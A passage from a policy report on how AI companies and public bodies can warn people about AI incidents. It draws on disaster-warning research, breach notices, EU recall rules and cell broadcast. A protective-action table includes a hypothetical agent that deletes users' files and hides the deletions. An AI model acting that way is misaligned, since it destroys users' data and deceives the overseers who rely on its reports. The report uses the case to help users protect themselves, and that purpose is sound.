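Trust in the US government is not much better, and it depends heavily on party. In a survey published in September, AP-NORC (2026) found that only 44% of American adults had at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Federal information can't have become both more and less accurate over those two years, so at least one group's trust moved in the wrong direction. A federal warning about an AI incident would probably meet the same divided response, although the survey question wasn't about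 AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. This doesn't show whether they would believe a warning from the body that set those standards. If the body were unfamiliar, they would have no past warnings by which to judge it.

The company could reasonably send urgent warnings itself, since it has the facts and the contact details, and an outside body with access to its logs could check those warnings later. A government agency could send the warning when the company refuses to, or when the people at risk aren't its customers. If the company and the agency both have to send warnings, they should agree on the facts and instructions first.

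### Warnings that anything could be fake

A general government warning that AI can now imitate any voice may make people more suspicious of genuine calls as well as fraudulent ones.

Suppose a bank's customers receive 1,000 calls supposedly from its fraud department. Of these, 900 are genuine, and fraudsters with cloned voices make the other 100. The table shows how many calls customers might refuse after different warnings. The numbers are made up to show how the warnings' effects differ in kind.

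| | Fraudulent calls refused (of 100) | Genuine calls refused (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30 | 45 |
| General: "AI can imitate any voice" | 60 | 270 |
| Specific: "Callers are asking customers to move money to a 'safe account'. We never do this." | 80 | 54 |

The general warning stops 30 more frauds but makes customers refuse 225 more genuine calls, some of which would have told them about a real theft. The general warning is worthwhile only if refusing a genuine call does less than about 13% (30 divided by 225) of the harm of falling for a fraudulent one. The specific warning stops 50 more frauds and makes customers refuse only nine more genuine calls, because it gives them a way to tell the calls apart instead of making them more suspicious of every call.

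Research on uncertainty indirectly supports preferring specific statements. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a vague remark that a figure might be wrong damaged trust in the figure more than a precise range did. Doubt about one claim also apparently need not spread to others. In the third and fourth experiments, people who had read about the uncertainty were no less trusting of government statistics in general, or of journalists who write such articles, even when the topic was immigration, which divides British opinion. The Hawaiian survey also suggests that doubt can stay limited, since respondents had more confidence in tsunami warnings than in missile warnings, though some had lost faith in their local government altogether.

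However, an unemployment figure is very different from a cloned voice. Readers have no personal stake in whether the figure is slightly wrong, but someone who has nearly lost their savings to a fraudster may stop answering the phone. People also learn from a deepfake warning that somebody is trying to deceive them, which they would not learn from a statistical range.

General warnings may also tell people little they don't already know. The Quinnipiac pollsters found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself becoming a threat, although 73% were concerned about that too. AP-NORC found that only 37% thought it was easy to know whether information is true. People who already doubt what they see and hear may learn more from a description of a current fraud than from being told to be doubtful.

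If the bank's warning describes only the "safe account" story, customers may relax when a caller tells a different one, and fraudsters can change their story within days. Advice to hang up and ring the number on the bank card works whatever the story. It also lets customers who doubt a genuine call confirm that it was genuine, so they don't have to trust every caller or none. A good warning would describe the current fraud and include this check. Users need a similar way to confirm that a warning really came from their provider, because warnings can be forged too.

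### Practices that help people judge a source

People can't match their trust to a source's reliability if they never learn how its warnings turned out. As Trainor and colleagues describe, the US National Weather Service tracks and reports how early its tornado warnings come, how many tornadoes it misses, what share it detects and its false alarm ratio. AI companies could publish a similar **record of warnings and outcomes**. It would have to include missed events, or a company could improve its record by warning less often, as the computer with the 40% threshold did. It should also show how sure the company was at the time, and whether each warning that wasn't followed by harm was a false alarm or a close call. Someone outside the company should check that classification, because the company has an interest in the result.

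A company's accuracy is hard to estimate from a short record. If three of its ten warnings were right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%. With 30 right out of 100, the range narrows to between about 21% and 40%. Few companies will issue 100 public warnings in a decade, so a shared record covering the whole industry would be useful sooner, although it would hide differences between careful and careless companies. The range from ten warnings may still be narrow enough for deciding whether to take easy precautions, since changing the password in the first example was worthwhile at any accuracy above 2.5%.

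Companies should also say what they don't know, as *False Alarms and Near Misses* recommends. A provider might write that it has confirmed the intrusion but doesn't yet know whether the intruder copied attachments, and that it will write again by 6 pm. If it later finds that attachments were copied, the first message will still have been accurate. Ranges and probabilities work better than "may" or "possibly", as long as the provider has some basis for the numbers.

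**Explaining false alarms** matters most when the original warning was reasonable. Mackie compares a good warning to fire insurance, which is worth buying even if the house never burns down. A provider could explain a false alarm to its users in the same way: "We saw signs that suggested a one-in-five chance of an attack, but they turned out to come from a faulty update." If staff caused the false alarm by mistake, the provider should also say what it has changed. After its false alert, Hawaii's agency began requiring two people to approve each alert. That makes an accidental warning less likely but may delay a real one if the second person is hard to find.

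Finally, the sender should **announce when the danger is over**, whether or not the warning was right. A user might give up $5 of convenience a day to prevent a $1,000 theft. If the all-clear comes within a day, heeding the warning is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 0.5%. If the user hears nothing and waits ten days to be safe, the cost is $50 and the threshold rises to 5%. A provider known for prompt all-clears can therefore warn earlier and on weaker evidence.

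## What the message should say

Even a source with an excellent record can send a useless message. If a provider tells its users only that it is "investigating a security issue", they can't tell whether they are at risk or what to do. Researchers have tested what short disaster warnings need to contain, but nobody seems to have run the same tests on warnings about AI.

### Five contents

Most of this research builds on five types of content that Mileti and Sorensen identified in 1990. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023), a collection of ready-made warning phrases from Jeannette Sutton's research project, lists them as the source, the hazard and its consequences, the place and people at risk, the protective action, and the time by which people should act. The last column of the table applies them to a hijacked email assistant with the invented name Wren.

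| Content | What the reader needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who sent the message | "Wren security team" |
| Hazard and consequences | What is happening and how it could hurt them | "An intruder can read your email through Wren and send messages in your name." |
| Who and where | Whether it concerns them | "This concerns you if you connected Wren to an email account before 9 March. Wren's calendar is safe to use." |
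| What to do | The exact steps | "Open your email account's settings, choose 'connected apps' and remove Wren." |
| By when | How urgent it is | "Do this now. We will write again by 6 pm." |

Mileti and Peek explain that details help people see why they should take the recommended action. People who hear only that radioactive material might escape from a power plant could imagine almost anything. If they know it will drift downwind like a cloud, they can see why they should close the car windows. Similarly, Wren's users might think a new email password will keep the intruder out. If the message says that the intruder is using the access they gave Wren, they can see why they need to remove Wren itself.

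"Evacuate" is too vague an instruction, because some people will go no further than the front yard. "Secure your account" has the same fault. Mileti and Peek also advise senders to say who is *not* at risk and why, because otherwise some people outside the danger zone will leave too and block the roads. In an AI incident, users who disconnect a safe assistant lose a useful service and may tie up the helpline.

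The message should also use plain words. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* (Snair, Miller and Erwin) gives an example of a bad alert, in which a fictional county orders everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols immediately". An AI company could easily write "revoke OAuth scopes following connector compromise" when it means "remove Wren from your connected apps".

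To compile the Lexicon, the researchers took apart 470 message templates from eight American metropolitan areas. They asked 15 hazard specialists to check the contents and communication experts to look for jargon and unintended effects. The group dropped "stay away from sick people", for example, because it could stigmatise some people and because nobody can reliably tell who is sick in public. The Lexicon covers 48 hazards and 112 protective actions, but it doesn't cover AI incidents or cyberattacks.

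A similar list for AI would save time in an emergency, when officials often have to write from scratch. More than 1,200 people have attended federal webinars on writing alerts since 2020, and only about 10% said they had prepared any 90-character messages.

### Ninety characters or 360

Emergency alerts on American phones were limited to 90 characters (about 15 words) until 2019, when the limit rose to 360 (about 60 words). Sutton and Kuligowski (2019), in *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels*, observe that the designers of such systems focused on technical requirements and largely overlooked what people in danger need to know. A study for the Department of Homeland Security had already concluded that 90 characters were too few to convince people to protect themselves, according to Government Technology's *Longer Messages Are Needed for Wireless Emergency Alerts*.

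Few real alerts contain everything they should. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* analysed 6,080 alerts from 2012 to 2022 and found all five contents in only 8.5% of them, though the 360-character alerts were more often complete. About 69% of the sample used the shorter format, according to Olson's presentation of the same name. The sample left out National Weather Service alerts, so the figures for all American alerts may be different.

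Longer messages usually contain more facts, so comparing messages by length can't show whether people need more words or just the missing facts. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the two by testing three types of message for each of five hazards: blackouts, law enforcement incidents, infectious diseases, heavy snow and chemical releases. One was an incomplete message in the style agencies use now, one was a complete message in the same style, and one followed the Lexicon. People who read the Lexicon message understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to follow its instructions than people who read either of the others. This suggests that wording and structure matter even when all the facts are there. But the team was testing its own product, so replication by other researchers would be more convincing.

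The order of a message's contents seems to matter a little. START, a research consortium on terrorism, tested versions of an alert about a radiological hazard. A version that began with the source and "Take shelter now" did slightly better than one that began with the hazard and ended with the source. *The Warning Lexicon* recommends source, hazard, location, action and time for 360-character messages, but puts the time before the action in shorter ones. The FCC, the American communications regulator, also puts the sending agency's name first in its templates for tornado alerts. An AI company can safely put the source first and worry less about the order of the rest.

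Most of these experiments measured what people thought of a message, not what they did about it. *The Warning Lexicon* explains that someone reading a hypothetical alert can't see the sky or watch the neighbours, and that people tend to overestimate how readily they would act. Kim, Martel and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Emergency Alert messages*, got closer to real behaviour by simulating a shooting and an explosion on a college campus. Only about one in five people who received the alerts took immediate protective action. A message can therefore score well on understanding and belief even if most people don't act on it immediately.

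### Milling

Disaster researchers use the word "milling" for the checking that most people do before they act on a warning. Milling is useful, but it takes time. Suppose an intruder is copying 200 emails a minute from each mailbox. If a user spends 20 minutes checking whether the warning is real, the intruder copies 4,000 of their emails in that time. If a fuller message cut the checking to five minutes, the intruder would copy 1,000.

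A fuller message can shorten milling by answering questions people would otherwise take elsewhere. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018) tested this by giving people mobile alerts with different amounts of information and asking, among other things, how much more they would want to know before acting. *The Warning Lexicon* cites the experiment as evidence that clear messages reduce delay and that very short ones are harder to act on. The study for the Department of Homeland Security likewise found that 90-character alerts caused milling. It recommended adding web links, which alerts could not carry at the time.

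A link in an AI incident warning gives people somewhere to check, but "your account is in danger, click here" could also look like a message from a fraudster. A provider can avoid this problem by telling users which settings menu to open instead of including a link.

Milling, the checking people do before they act on a warning, also carries a danger with AI that it doesn't have with floods. Many users of a hijacked assistant would probably ask it whether the warning was genuine, and the intruder could make it answer that everything was fine. The warning should tell users not to ask the assistant, and name a place to check that the intruder doesn't control. Users also can't see others responding, as they might see neighbours packing their cars before a flood, so the warning could include a true statement such as "31,000 of our 40,000 users have already removed Wren". Nobody appears to have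 tested such a line in an AI warning, but it would tell people what others are doing, which they otherwise try to find out.

### What breach notices get wrong

The closest thing to an AI warning that most people have received is a letter about a data breach. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 such notices that companies sent to American consumers in the first half of 2018. The median notice had 1,575 words and would take over six minutes to read. On a standard readability score, 97% were difficult or fairly difficult. A warning can be fuller than a 360-character alert and still be much shorter than the typical breach notice, which is about 26 times as long as such an alert.

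Companies used hedges such as "may" and "likely" in 70% of the notices, which left it unclear whether the reader was affected. Only 14% of the notices stated clearly that the incident had happened and which data it had compromised. In 40%, the company said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data. Zou and colleagues point out that this may be true but doesn't rule out misuse later.

Some of the hedges were probably honest, because companies often don't know what an intruder opened. The researchers worked only from the letters, so they couldn't tell which companies knew more than they wrote. But a company can say definitely what it doesn't know. For nuclear accidents, Mileti and Peek suggest that officials say firmly that they can't know whether there will be an explosion and that people within two miles should leave now.

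The advice in the notices was hard to use. The median notice recommended eight actions and the longest list had 16, with little guidance on which to do first. One of the stronger protections is a credit freeze, which stops anyone from opening new credit in the reader's name, but 73% of the notices mentioned it only in an appendix, among many other options. Only nine notices linked the stolen data to a particular kind of misuse. One warned of fraudulent tax filings, which gave readers a reason to file their own returns early.

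Most notices with headings used the ones California prescribes, in the same order: what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing, and what you can do. An AI warning should tell readers what they can do before it describes what the company is doing.

Better letters would not get everyone to protect themselves. The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, exposed the records of almost half the US population. Ten days later, fewer than 1% of people had frozen their credit. In earlier research, Zou and colleagues found that people did nothing because they thought they wouldn't be victims, didn't know what protections existed, or put off acting until something went wrong. A letter can easily tell people about the protections. A deadline may get them to act sooner, and a plain "your data was in the stolen file" may persuade them that they are at risk.

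### Recalls and forbidden words

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires companies to notify directly and without undue delay every affected consumer they can identify, using any customer contact details they hold. If they can't reach everyone, Article 35 requires them to publish a clear and visible notice through other channels, such as their website, social media and shops.

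Article 36 sets out what a written recall notice must contain. The notice must have the headline "Product safety recall" and show the product's picture, name, brand, and batch or serial number, with a drawing of where to find the number if necessary. It must describe the hazard, tell people to stop using the product immediately, explain the repair, replacement or refund on offer, and give a free phone number or an interactive online service. Companies may not use expressions that make the risk seem smaller, such as "voluntary", "precautionary" or "in rare situations", or say that there have been no reported accidents.

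According to Mondaq's *Navigating the EU's New GPSR*, a third of consumers keep using a dangerous product after seeing a recall notice, and the EU blames notices that confuse people or play down the risk. That is plausible, but some people probably keep the product because they need it or returning it is a nuisance. The regulation also addresses this by requiring companies to pay for returns and usually to offer a choice of remedies.

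The rules seem to be written for physical goods, and it isn't clear that they would cover an online assistant. The ban on reassuring words needs some adjustment for AI warnings. A manufacturer has normally decided that a product is dangerous before recalling it, and the owner of a faulty toaster loses little by accepting a refund. An AI provider may want to issue a watch when the chance of an attack is only 15%. Leaving out that figure would mislead people who would lose a lot by disconnecting, and the evidence on trust supports stating it.

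The provider should leave out vague reassurance but keep the facts. The phrase "out of an abundance of caution" contains no information. "No evidence of misuse" becomes useful if the provider adds what it examined: "We have checked our logs since 2 March and found no copied files. We have no logs from before then."

The European Commission's template for recall notices has a sensible exception. Companies don't have to tell people to stop using a product that is safe to use temporarily under certain conditions, as long as the notice states those conditions. A hospital that relies on an AI assistant to pass messages between wards could keep using it for a day if staff confirm every urgent message by telephone.

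### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

From 2002 to 2011, the United States rated the risk of terrorism with five colours, from green for low to red for severe. Travellers who heard at an airport that the level had risen from yellow to orange learned that the risk was "high" instead of "elevated", but most had no idea what to do differently. Janet Napolitano, the homeland security secretary who abolished the colours, said they had given the public "little practical information", according to OODA Loop.

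Early on, the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security tell agencies and states, where possible, about the nature, place and time of a threat and how to protect against it. These are four of the five contents of a warning, with only the source missing. The department then became more specific about which places and industries were at risk.

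A task force reviewed the system in 2009. According to its summary, published by Security Debrief, the colours worked poorly for the public but reasonably well for police forces, companies and government agencies, because these had drawn up plans for each level. The members split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but agreed that alerts should name the region and industry under threat and include steps people could take. They also noticed that the level rose more easily than it fell, and suggested lowering it automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up.

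These were the judgements of officials and experts, and the summary includes no measurements of how people responded. The public may also have lost confidence because repeated alerts weren't followed by an attack. Still, the contrast between the two audiences makes sense, because a level is useful shorthand for people who have already decided what to do when they hear it. Engineers at an AI company may know what a "severity 1" incident requires of them, but the company's users don't. A two-level system of watches and warnings for AI would fail in the same way if the messages gave only the level.

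The replacement system came closer to what warning researchers recommend. According to the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), each alert would summarise the threat, explain what the government was doing, list steps people could take and give an end date.

### Where an AI incident is, and what to do about it

Tornado warnings name counties and roads, and Sutton (2025) advises officials to use landmarks and physical boundaries that people know. But an AI incident may not be tied to a place. It may affect one version of a product, accounts with a particular feature switched on, or anyone who used the service on a certain day. The serial number in a recall notice is therefore a better model than a landmark, especially when a drawing shows where to find it.

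A warning about software that people install can list the affected version numbers. Users of an online assistant often can't see which version they had on a given day, so a date and an activity are more useful, such as "if you asked Wren to pay a bill between 9 and 11 March". When the people at risk aren't users, the message has to describe a situation they would recognise, such as a call from a grandchild who needs bail money.

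The cause is often unclear in the first hours, when a warning would help most. The message can leave it out as long as the instruction doesn't depend on it. For example, if Wren is sending strange emails, users should remove its access whether the cause is an intruder or a bug. If the instruction depends on the cause, the provider should recommend a precaution that covers both possibilities and say that the advice may change. Mileti and Peek advise that each update repeat what the last message said, then explain what has changed and why. Otherwise, a correction can seem to contradict the earlier warning.

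The protective action is the hardest part of the message to write. The Lexicon sorts its actions into categories such as shelter, evacuate, refrain, obtain and contact, and some of these also apply to AI incidents. Removing an agent's access to files, for instance, is a kind of evacuation, of files rather than people. But the disaster researchers could ask specialists to confirm advice that communities had used for years. No such body of advice exists for AI incidents, so the actions below are proposals.

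| Kind of event | Do first | Do next | Don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model behaviour: an agent deletes files and hides the deletions | Stop the agent and remove its access to your files | Compare your files with your last backup | Ask the agent what it has deleted |
| Compromised system: an intruder controls an email assistant | Remove the assistant from your email account's connected apps | Change any passwords stored in your mailbox, and tell your contacts to ignore payment requests | Ask the assistant whether it is safe, or tell it to disconnect itself |
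| Emerging misuse: fraudsters clone relatives' voices | Hang up and ring the relative on a number you already have | If you have already paid, ring your bank | Use a number the caller gives you |

Each row gives only one first action because, as the breach notices show, readers can easily miss a good option in a list of eight. The last column is included because the natural way to check on an AI system is to ask it, but in the first two cases its answer is very weak evidence.

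A provider should test the steps in a warning before it needs to send one, because menus change and removing an app may not stop a task that is already running. Testing the draft instructions with ten ordinary users can reveal problems that expert review might miss, such as three of them ending up in the wrong menu.

### An example: wrong answers about voting

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the error could have made a voter miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step.

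An election office that wanted to warn voters might publish something like this (an illustration of a poor notice):

> This is a Level 2 election information advisory. Recent research suggests that some AI platforms may provide inaccurate or outdated information. There is no evidence that any voter has been unable to vote as a result. As a precaution, users should consult multiple sources.

Here is a better notice, also an illustration, for an invented county with an invented deadline:

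> Marsh County Elections Office, 27 October. AI chatbots are giving some voters wrong dates and rules for the 3 November election, and you could lose your chance to vote if you follow them. In a national test this month, about one in 17 chatbot answers on how to vote could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. This concerns you if you have asked any chatbot when, where or how to vote in Marsh County. If your information came from this office, you don't need to do anything. Check the chatbot's answer on the county elections website, or ring the number on your voter registration card, by 5 pm on Friday 30 October, when requests for postal ballots close. If you are voting in person, check before you set out.

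The better notice starts by naming its source, which the poor one doesn't do. Voters know their local election office better than a research group in another state, and the office is responsible for the correct answer. The notice can't be national, because voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out. For the same reason, a national test doesn't prove that chatbots give wrong answers about Marsh County, so the office should put its own voters' questions to a few of them before publishing.

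Zou and colleagues found hedges like "may potentially" and "in certain situations" in most breach notices, and the European recall rules forbid very similar wording. The better notice states what is happening and gives a figure. It uses one in 17, the rate of errors that could make someone lose their vote, rather than the more striking one in seven. Putting the higher rate beside "you could lose your chance to vote" would exaggerate the danger.

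The revised message leaves out the statement that there is no evidence of harm. The researchers tested the chatbots' answers but didn't study what happened to voters, so the lack of evidence gives little reason to think voters were unharmed. The message also leaves out "Level 2" because voters have no planned response to that level.

If a chatbot has given voters an outdated deadline, the notice should recommend one check, on their state's official election website. Advice to "consult multiple sources" could send them to a second chatbot with the same outdated deadline. The notice needs to name the official site because chatbots often fail to direct voters there. When the States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI this year, the chatbots did so less than half the time.

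The notice doesn't name any products, although a recall notice would have to. In Gardner's figures, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. A notice that named only the least accurate chatbots would reassure ChatGPT's users, who also need to check. The figures are also interim. The nonprofit planned its final report for early November, but the county doesn't have to wait for it, because the advice is the same for every chatbot.

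In 90 characters, the office could fit little more than "Marsh County Elections: AI may give wrong voting info. Check county website by Friday." This version brings back the hedge "may" and leaves out the consequence, the reason for the Friday deadline and who can ignore the message. Before acting, some voters would spend a few minutes trying to find out what the alert meant, quite possibly by asking a chatbot.

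The office should also publish the notice in Spanish and link it to a Spanish page. The services failed to answer 32% of the voting questions asked in Spanish and 14% of the same questions asked in English. When they answered in Spanish and cited an official source, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

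## Channels, reach and the authority to warn

Even a well-written notice from the Marsh County elections office could reach only the voters who visit its website. Some channels reach a known list of people, and others reach nearly everyone in an area. AI incidents often threaten people who are not on any list and live all over the country, so the sender usually has to combine several channels.

### Reaching people on a list

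A notice inside the product appears when users can act on it, and the provider can see who has acknowledged it. But it doesn't reach people who stopped using an assistant months ago without disconnecting it, and an intruder can exploit their connection just as easily. If the intruder controls what the assistant displays, even active users may never see the notice.

Email can reach dormant users whose addresses still work. But it is a poor first choice when an email assistant such as Wren has been hijacked, because the intruder could delete the warning before the user reads it. A text message avoids the mailbox, but the provider needs phone numbers, which some users won't have given.

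A second channel usually reaches fewer new people than one might expect, because people who miss the first message are more likely to miss the next. Suppose 24,000 of Wren's 40,000 users open the app on the day of a warning and see the notice there, and half of all users read an email about it. If opening the app were unrelated to reading the email, the email would reach 8,000 of the remaining 16,000. But people who have lost interest in Wren probably ignore its emails too. If only 35% of the 16,000 read this one, it reaches 5,600 more people, and 10,400 see neither message. The provider should disconnect Wren from those users' mailboxes itself if it can.

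When a model breaks into another organisation's computer, the developer has to contact that organisation. Direct contact is fast and precise if the right person gets the message, but the unread Medicare email shows that a sender can't assume this. The developer could ring the organisation's security staff, follow up in writing and ask for an acknowledgement. The organisation then has to warn its own customers or patients, because the developer doesn't know who they are.

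### Reaching people nobody can list

News media reach people who have never used the product, but editors decide whether to run the story, and they may lead with the most alarming detail and leave out the instructions. Many younger people have also moved away from traditional broadcasts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) notes that 51% of Americans aged 18 to 34 mainly use digital media and streaming services, and that streaming services don't have to carry emergency alerts.

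Police forces and consumer agencies publish fraud alerts, but few people are likely to read them before a fraudster rings, so the alerts depend on others to pass them on. Banks are well placed to do this because they can show a warning when a customer sets up an unusual transfer, and cashiers can warn customers withdrawing large sums. This would reach some of the grandparents who are about to hand cash to a courier.

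Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, include community organisations among the groups that could communicate credibly about AI risks. A church or a pensioners' club can explain voice cloning in its members' own language and answer their questions. This takes weeks and misses people who belong to no such group. It can help against a type of fraud that lasts for months, but not against an intrusion that began the same day.

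People harmed by a system they don't use are the hardest to reach. Someone whose letters are in a hijacked mailbox may never have heard of Wren and would be right to distrust an email from it. They are more likely to believe the mailbox's owner or their own bank, so the provider can give the owner and the bank a short warning to pass on.

### Cell broadcast

Cell broadcast sends one message from phone masts to every compatible phone in an area, including those of visitors. The sender doesn't need anyone's number, as the British government explains in *About Emergency Alerts*.

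The Common Alerting Protocol is a standard digital format that lets many systems read the same alert. In the United States, an authorised official writes an alert once and sends it to IPAWS, a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The gateway authenticates the sender, checks the format and passes the alert to phone networks, broadcasters, weather radio and internet services. The alert can include translations, images and links.

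The common format seems to make broadcasting more reliable. In the American test of October 2023, 96.6% of participating broadcasters and other outlets received the message, up from 89.3% in 2021. The FCC thought the main reason was probably that officials had started the 2023 test in the common format, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *EAS Test Report Released For October 2023 Event*.

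An AI warning in this format could also go to banks, app stores and browsers. The Congressional Research Service says internet companies can already receive the American feed if they sign an agreement with FEMA. Somebody would still have to decide which AI warnings belong in the feed, and the companies would have to agree to display them.

### How many people get the message

Phone alerts reach far more people than services that residents have to join. After a Dutch test on 1 December 2025, the justice minister told parliament that the alert system's reach had been stable for several years (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2026). RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024) describes a national survey carried out immediately after the American test of October 2023. The survey had more than 80,000 respondents, according to the podcast The Alerting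 Authority. CTA, a consumer technology trade association, ran its own survey and also asked about television (CTA, 2023).

Figures for opt-in services come from e-mc2.gr's *What Happens When Emergency Alerts Don't Alert Everyone?*, which cites researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, and from OPB's *Oregon emergency alert system more popular in rural areas than metro area* (2026).

| Channel | Where and when | Share reached or enrolled |
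|---|---|---|
| Cell broadcast | Netherlands, December 2025 | 92% of people aged 12 and over |
| Cell broadcast | United States, October 2023 (RAND) | About 91% of adults with working mobile phones |
| Phone | The same American test (CTA) | 95% of adults |
| Television | The same American test (CTA) | 15% of adults |
| Opt-in local alerts | Colorado | 40% of residents |
| Opt-in local alerts | Multnomah County area, Oregon, 2026 | 13% enrolled |

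The figures aren't strictly comparable. RAND's excludes people without a working phone, and the television figure is low partly because the test took place on a Wednesday afternoon. But the gap between automatic and opt-in alerts is too large to be explained by these differences, and it can matter a great deal in an emergency. When the Camp Fire reached Paradise, California, in 2018, officials sent warnings through an opt-in service that fewer than 40% of residents had joined, according to Rolling Stone's *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork*.

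Cell broadcast is also fast. In 38 American trials, the FCC found that alerts reached 91.1% of the volunteers in the target area, with a median delivery time of under two minutes. But the alerts also reached phones outside that area.

Even a reach of 92% leaves out more than a million people in the Netherlands. Veiligheidsregio Groningen, a regional safety authority, tells residents that phones in airplane mode or connected only to Wi-Fi don't receive the alerts. The Alerting Authority reports that reception in the American test varied with people's age, device, phone company and whether they lived in a rural area.

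Cell broadcast works in one direction only, so the sender can't tell which phones an alert has missed. A survey can measure how many people were missed, but only after it is too late to help them. People who receive an alert may still not know what to do. In Bitkom's *Warnungen kommen auf dem Smartphone an* (2026), a survey of 1,004 people in Germany, 86% of smartphone users had received a cell broadcast, but 55% of respondents didn't know how to behave in a crisis.

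### Language, disability and people without smartphones

In 2020, only 43% of American phone alerts and 24% of broadcast alerts went out in both English and Spanish, according to the Congressional Research Service. British alerts are in English, with Welsh added in Wales (IBTimes UK, *UK Emergency Alert System 2025*, 2025). People who can't read the language of an alert hear a siren but can't understand the text. Some will ask an AI assistant to translate it, which is a bad idea if the warning is about that assistant. An AI provider can do better than governments because it often knows which language each user has chosen.

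Disabled people face other obstacles. The Partnership for Inclusive Disaster Strategies' *IPAWS 2023 Survey Report* (2023) collected 421 responses after the American test. Respondents often complained that phone alerts were too loud, used small type, had no spoken version and disappeared once silenced. They weren't a random sample, so the survey doesn't show how common these problems are. AI companies could easily repeat them, though. A notice inside an app should work with screen readers and remain available after the user dismisses it.

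Written warnings aren't enough for some deaf people. The Dutch government is working with deaf people to add sign language to its alert app, because many people who were born deaf learned to sign before they learned Dutch. An AI company could publish a short sign-language video with a major warning.

The sender needs other channels to reach people without smartphones. In the German national warning day of September 2026, authorities tested radio, television, sirens, loudspeaker vans, town information boards and railway information systems as well as phones, according to BBK's *Bundesweiter Warntag 2026* (2026). Sirens can't explain a threat like voice cloning, so a warning about it would need a channel such as radio. A letter from the bank would also reach many older customers with only a landline, who may be among the most likely targets.

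### When attackers go after the channel

In November 2025, many American cities and counties lost CodeRED, a service they relied on to send residents severe weather warnings, evacuation notices and other alerts. A criminal group called INC Ransom said it had broken into the vendor's systems on 1 November and encrypted files on 10 November, after ransom talks failed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*.

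FEMA then cut off gateway access for authorities that used CodeRED to write their alerts, according to City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025). This was presumably to stop the attackers from sending false alerts, but some counties lost their main service and their access to cell broadcast at the same time. Beltrami County, Minnesota, listed its remaining channels in *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025). They included its website and two Facebook pages, which reach only residents who think to check them.

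Repairing the service took weeks, and some accounts were missing afterward because the vendor restored subscriber data from a backup dated 31 March. Weld County, Colorado, announced on 16 December that it could send alerts again, 36 days after customers had lost access (*Crisis24 to serve as emergency notification system for residents*, 2025).

The subscribers needed a warning too. Morton County (2025), in North Dakota, told residents that the intruders might have taken their names, addresses, phone numbers and CodeRED passwords. Anyone who had used the same password elsewhere needed to change it. The intruders also had a list of people who expected urgent messages from their county, which would help them send forged ones.

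An AI provider's backup channel should therefore use a different supplier and different login details from the main channel. The Dutch minister sees a similar weakness in relying on phone alerts alone, because a hostile state could disrupt the phone network. The government has considered a new network of sirens as a second channel but hasn't found the money for it.

### Forged warnings and how to check a real one

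FEMA's gateway checks who sent an alert, but people can't see that check on their phones. In 2023 an advisory committee to the FCC worried that malicious software could display a realistic false alert and lead people to a dangerous link. The check also fails if an attacker takes over a genuine sender's account. The Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* describes past break-ins to state and local alerting systems.

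Fraudsters can also exploit the attention that follows a real alert. Nine days after Britain tested its emergency alerts in September 2025, ISPreview UK's *Beware Email Scams Seeking Feedback on the UK's Emergency Alerts Test* (2025) reported fake government emails asking people to complete a survey about the test. After a widely reported AI incident, users should expect fake messages about securing their accounts. Genuine alerts can also look suspicious. The BBC (2025) reported that some people received a garbled message in the same test.

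Denbighshire County Council's *Emergency Alerts* tells residents who doubt an alert to check the government's alerts page or ask neighbours, friends and relatives nearby whether they received it too. Asking neighbours works well for cell broadcast because everyone in the area should have the same message, but it doesn't help Wren's users, whose neighbours probably don't use Wren.

Those users can open the provider's website by typing its address or using a saved bookmark, and look for the same warning there. If the intruder might also control the website, they need confirmation from somewhere else, such as the national cyber agency's site. The provider should tell users where to look before an incident happens, because a forged warning can include directions to a forged confirmation page.

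How carefully people should check a warning depends on what it asks them to do. If it asks them to disconnect an assistant through their own email settings, they can do so first and check afterwards, since a forged message would cause only minor inconvenience. If it asks them to move money, install software or reveal a password, they should do nothing until they have confirmed it independently. Providers can make this rule easier to follow by never putting such requests in a warning.

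### Who may issue a warning

Any company can write to its own users without permission, but official alert networks strictly limit who can send alerts. In the United States, federal, state, local, territorial and tribal bodies can apply to FEMA for this authority. A 2020 audit found that local authorities with access covered 70% of the population. Where local authorities lack access, an official may have to ask the state to send the alert, which takes time. In Germany, responsibility for alerts is split between the federal civil protection office, the states' interior ministries and local authorities.

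Four kinds of organisation could plausibly warn the public about an AI incident. The table gives a rough judgement of each, and the details vary by country.

| Issuer | Knowledge | Speed | Legal power | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
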